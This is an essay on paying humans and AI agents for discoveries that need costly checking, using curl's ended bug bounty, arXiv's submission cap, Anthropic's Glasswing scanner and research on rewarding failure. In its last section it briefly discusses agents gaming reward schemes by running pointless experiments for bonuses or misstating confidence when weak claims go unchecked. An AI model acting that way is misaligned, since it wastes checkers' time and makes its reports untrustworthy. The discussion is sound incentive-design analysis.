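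AlphaBet varies the difficulty of its training tasks by forecasting each event on several dates. Its 1,028 training events produced 3,965 forecasting tasks, each using only the news available by its forecast date. An event that is hard to predict two months ahead may be much easier in the final week, so the model trains on both harder and easier versions. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates consistently gave better forecasts than training on one.

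## Paying research agents for discoveries that someone must check

A research agent here means a person or AI system that looks for new results and submits them. A training program can grade an answer with almost no effort if it already has the right one. A new discovery has no answer key, so someone has to check it, and checking can take days even if the claim took seconds to write. A wrong claim can therefore waste a day of the checker's work, even though the agent may lose nothing by submitting it.

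### A fee or a deposit

Suppose a valid result is worth $1,000 to a sponsor, who pays the agent that amount for it, and each check costs the sponsor $50. A submission is worth checking if its chance of being valid is above 5%, because $50 is 5% of $1,000. But if submitting is free, the agent expects to gain from any guess that could be valid. A guess with a one in a thousand chance earns the agent $1 on average and costs the sponsor $50 to check.

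The sponsor can charge a fee of $50 per submission. The agent then expects to earn 1,000p − 50, which is positive only if p is above 5%. Or the sponsor can take a deposit, D, and keep it only if the result turns out to be invalid. The agent then expects to earn

1,000p − D(1 − p),

which is zero at 5% if D is 1,000 × 0.05/0.95, or about $53. The same formula sets the penalty for wrong answers in an exam with a threshold of 5%.

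| Chance of being valid | Free submission | Fee of $50 | Deposit of about $53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$1 | −$49 | −$52 |
| 5% | +$50 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | +$100 | +$50 | +$53 |
| 90% | +$900 | +$850 | +$895 |

The agent's gains and losses are about 1.05 times as large under the deposit as under the fee, so both charges lead to the same decisions. But under the deposit, the sponsor covers most of the cost of checking an agent who is right 90% of the time, because that agent loses only about $5 per submission on average, compared with $50 under the fee.

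A newcomer who is usually right should therefore prefer the deposit if they trust the checker. A checker who keeps the deposit when they reject work has an extra reason to reject good work, and newcomers cannot easily tell whether this happens.

Either charge makes it difficult to pursue honest long shots. Suppose a newcomer has $200 and several unrelated ideas, each with a 10% chance of being valid. Each is worth submitting, but the newcomer can afford only four fees or three lost deposits. The chance of at least one success before the money runs out is 34% with the fee and 27% with the deposit. A rich laboratory that can afford 29 attempts has a 95% chance. The sponsor could let newcomers submit a few results for free, but only if it can stop people from coming back under new names.

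The fee also has to be higher if the sponsor can't buy more checks. Suppose the same few experts do all the checking, and each submission takes the place of another with a 15% chance of being valid. Checking that other submission would have gained the sponsor $100, which is its expected value of $150 minus $50 for the check. Checking the new one therefore costs $150, made up of $50 for the check and $100 of lost value, and the threshold rises to 15%.

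### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a great deal of other software relies on it. From April 2019, people who reported security flaws in curl could earn a reward, known as a bug bounty. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, reports that the programme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, which is about $1,150 each. Daniel Stenberg leads the project. Another organisation paid the rewards, but curl's own maintainers had to check the reports.

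Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the team had to check more than 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from fewer than seven. At $50 per check, 20 checks would cost $1,000, the whole value of the result in the earlier example.

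Stenberg tried less drastic remedies before ending the bounty. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people didn't work well either, because they could open a new account the next day.

The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg gave three reasons: a flood of worthless AI-written reports, a decline in the quality of reports from people, and reporters who seemed keener to find fault than to help. The project wrote in its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

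People had suggested charging a small fee instead. Stenberg objected that collecting money internationally is complicated, that refunds and complaints would create more work, and that a fee would deter some people with real findings. The last objection applies to the newcomer with $200. The first two concern administrative work that the simple model leaves out, and which matters a lot to a small team.

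The bounty alone probably doesn't explain the rise in curl's reports. Reports stayed flat or fell slightly at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspected money was a large part of the explanation but said he didn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

By April, Stenberg no longer considered worthless reports a problem. His *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%. Removing the reward may have helped, but AI models had also improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Curl's experience can't show how much each change contributed.

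The better reports created a different problem because there were so many of them. curl received three or four a week in September 2025. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). During one week in October, about ten arrived each day.

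A fee that discouraged only guesses below 5% would have let most of these reports through. Many were worth the team's time individually, and Stenberg reported in his weekly update of 16 October 2026 that one release came with 24 published vulnerabilities. But together they were more than the team could handle. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low and medium severity flaws in public. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that this lets outsiders help assess them. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity, so the change could move much of the checking out of the private queue.

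### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

A sponsor who can't charge people can limit how often they submit. Researchers share papers on the website arXiv, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators try to keep out poor ones. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these led to almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*).

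Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. It calls the limit a stopgap. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time with low-quality papers.

*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October. October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Doubling in two years requires an average rise of about 3% a month. The limit may therefore have slowed the growth a little, but one month is too short to tell.

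One weakness is that the limit applies only to the person who submits the paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026) points out that paper mills, which produce fake or worthless papers for sale, can do the same.

A limit also doesn't discourage people who have only guesses from submitting them. At the earlier prices, two free submissions that each have a 1% chance of being valid earn their author $20 on average and cost $100 to check. The same limit lets a laboratory with five results, each 90% likely to be valid, submit only two. Each of the other three is worth an expected $850 after the cost of checking, so the limit delays $2,550 of expected value. A limit works best when people have more results than they can submit and know which are strongest.

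arXiv counts rejected papers towards the limit, so a weak paper can use up a place that a stronger one needed. Avasthi objects that this encourages researchers to censor themselves, and that it hurts people who want to share small or negative results. A researcher with one publishable discovery and a list of failed experiments will probably use the month's places on the discovery.

arXiv also announced in May that it would ban people who submitted AI-generated junk for a year. A ban is like a deposit paid in future access. It is a severe loss for a researcher with many papers still to publish but costs almost nothing to someone using a disposable account. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing one, which makes replacement accounts harder to get but also makes it harder for honest newcomers to start.

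SocArXiv, a similar site for social science, used a cruder filter. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away most papers about AI, partly to relieve its moderators (Cohen, 2026). This reduced their work but excluded good papers along with bad ones.

### Thousands of flaws found, a few hundred fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives software companies and open-source projects access to its AI models to find security flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity, who works at the security company VulnCheck. The table shows the project's status on 2 November.

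| | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those, duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Of those, reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Of those, marked fixed | 217 |

Nobody outside Anthropic has had a chance to judge most of the remaining findings, so those are not failed guesses. Anthropic said in October that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Finding more doesn't help much while people are still checking the earlier ones. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

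The figure of 217 is probably too harsh. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article that checks VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's, reports that Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, about 12% of those it has reported. Neither figure includes flaws that companies fix in their own software. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

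Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real also calls for caution. Cornelißen explains that the figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms checked, and that it counts as real both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created a vulnerability.

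If only vulnerabilities count, 40 of the 45 reports failed, but if ordinary bugs count as well, only four did. Stenberg thought the reports were good but far too eager to call bugs vulnerabilities. A sponsor could discourage this by also paying a smaller reward for ordinary bugs. Suppose an agent is sure it has found a bug. It can report an ordinary bug for $100, or claim a vulnerability and either earn $1,000 if it is right or lose a $53 deposit if it is wrong. Claiming a vulnerability pays more on average only if the chance of being right is above about 14.5%.

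### When checking is almost free

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a computer check every step. If such a check costs 5 cents instead of $50, a $1,000 result is worth checking whenever the chance of success is above one in 20,000. Checking a thousand failed attempts costs $50, so the sponsor can reward successes and ignore failures. Whoever runs the agent still pays for the computing time to generate the attempts, so they have a reason not to submit complete nonsense.

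The checks have to be extremely reliable, though. Suppose one attempt in 20,000 is valid and a faulty checker accepts one in 10,000 of the others. Then only about one in three accepted results is valid, and paying for accepted results would mostly reward agents for finding flaws in the checker. Even with a perfect proof checker, someone has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

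curl relies on a similar kind of automatic check for proposed changes to its code. In January 2026, while the bug bounty was collapsing, Stenberg wrote that junk code was much less of a problem because nobody had to look at a change until it had passed 200 automated jobs. Many failed attempts therefore took up almost none of the maintainers' time.

This protection had weakened by the autumn. Stenberg's weekly update of 24 October 2026 describes a steep rise in changes written partly with AI. Their quality was uneven, and he suspected that some contributors didn't understand the code they were submitting. Automated jobs can test a change, but a person still has to decide whether it is a good idea. curl now allows each contributor only two open changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

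### Tolerating failure

Charging for failure seems to conflict with economic research on how to motivate innovation. In Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the best payment scheme tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success. It also gives people job security and timely feedback.

To see why, suppose a researcher has three rounds of work. A known method succeeds half the time. A new method either always works (30% chance) or never works (70% chance), and one trial shows which. If it fails, the researcher can return to the known method. The table shows the number of successes the researcher expects to be paid for.

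| Payment rule | Known method | Try the new method first |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for every success | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Pay for every success, but fire anyone who fails in the first round | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Pay only for successes in the last two rounds | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The new method is slightly better for the sponsor. Firing people for an early failure makes it worse for the researcher, and ignoring the first round makes it much more attractive.

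In *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2011) tested this idea in a laboratory. People ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and could change its location, recipe and price. One group received a fixed wage, another received a share of all their profits, and a third received a share of their profits from only the last ten rounds. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of the third group ended with the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid a share of all their profits.

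This is good evidence that paying for early results can discourage exploration. But the lemonade stand had a best location to find, and the computer calculated everyone's profits automatically. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two other institutions have registered a study that uses the same task, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*. It was due to end in April 2026, but the registry still lists it as ongoing.

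Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for the same effect among life scientists. They compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which offers long-term funding and tolerates early failure, with accomplished scientists on shorter grants from the US National Institutes of Health. After their appointment, the Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group's output would predict, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%.

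The Hughes institute tries to pick people who are about to make important discoveries, and some of them would have made those discoveries on any grant. The study adjusted for differences such as past publications, but it couldn't adjust for promise that only the selection committee had noticed. Hughes scientists also get generous funding, which could explain some of the difference. The study makes tolerance of failure look promising, but 96% probably overstates its effect.

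The sponsor can tolerate failed experiments and still charge for failed claims. A failed lemonade recipe reduced one person's profits, but a false vulnerability report takes up other people's time, so none of this supports letting agents submit weak claims for free.

### What carries over to AI agents

Suppose an AI agent has an idea with a 2% chance of being right, and a correct submission earns $1,000. If the agent pays a $50 fee to submit the idea without testing it, it loses $30 on average. If a $5 experiment can show whether the idea is right, and the agent submits only if it is, its expected gain is 2% of $950 minus $5, or $14. Also charging $50 for each failed experiment would turn that gain into an expected loss of $35, and an agent trained on this reward would learn to avoid long shots.

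It therefore makes sense to give the agent a fixed budget for experiments and deduct reward only for claims. A bonus for every experiment would be a mistake, since the agent could earn it by running pointless ones. The deduction for claims also shouldn't be too large early in training. Bottman and Oblomkov's models stopped answering when the penalty was far above what their accuracy could support.

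An agent's stated confidence can help the checker decide which claims to check first. Suppose each check costs $50 and each valid result is worth $1,000. An agent submits 100 claims, giving ten of them a 60% chance of being valid and the other 90 a 2% chance, and these estimates are accurate. Checking all 100 costs $5,000 and yields 7.8 valid results on average, for a net value of $2,800. Checking only the ten most likely claims costs $500 and yields six on average, for a net value of $5,500.

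But if nobody ever checks the weak claims, the agent has no reason to state their probabilities honestly. For an extra $450, the sponsor can check one in ten of them at random and multiply the confidence score on each checked claim by ten. The agent's expected score is then the same as if the sponsor had checked them all, so the agent still does best by reporting honestly.

The combined reward for an answer and its confidence also needs a fee per claim when an agent can make unlimited claims. An honest agent earns an average of $1,000 × p² on a claim with probability p of being right, so even a claim with a 1% chance earns 10 cents. A $2.50 fee makes claims with less than a 5% chance unprofitable. The fee can be much smaller than $50 because the reward for weak claims is already small.

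Negative results deserve some credit if they save others from repeating the work. If ten laboratories would each spend $200 on the same dead end, the first to report it could save the other nine a total of $1,800. But "I tried this and it failed" is easy to write, and checking whether someone tried properly may take as long as repeating the experiment. Paying for every such report would encourage agents to run experiments that everyone already expected to fail.

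The sponsor could instead pay the agent for how much it improves a forecast, as a subsidised market does. If other researchers thought an idea had a 30% chance of working and the agent's evidence lowers that to 3%, the log score improves by 0.47 bits when the idea fails. Lowering a 1% chance to 0.1% adds only 0.013 bits. This scheme requires someone to eventually settle whether the idea works, which may never happen for abandoned ideas.

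Limits on submissions have to apply to whoever runs the agents, because one person can run thousands of copies. A limit on open submissions, like curl's, has an advantage over a monthly limit because it adjusts to the checkers' speed. A contributor limited to two open submissions can send about one a day if checking takes two days, but only about one a week if it takes two weeks.

Researchers have tested some of these ideas on AI systems, but mostly where answers are easy to grade. Ye and colleagues used a proper scoring rule to train AlphaBet, which researches the news before it forecasts, and graded its forecasts against what happened. Che and colleagues had models answer every question during training and applied a confidence threshold only afterwards, which is similar to letting an agent explore freely but claim selectively. Nobody seems to have published a 2026 experiment that trains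 research agents with a fee or deposit for each claim, or that rewards them for negative results while counting the cost of human checking.
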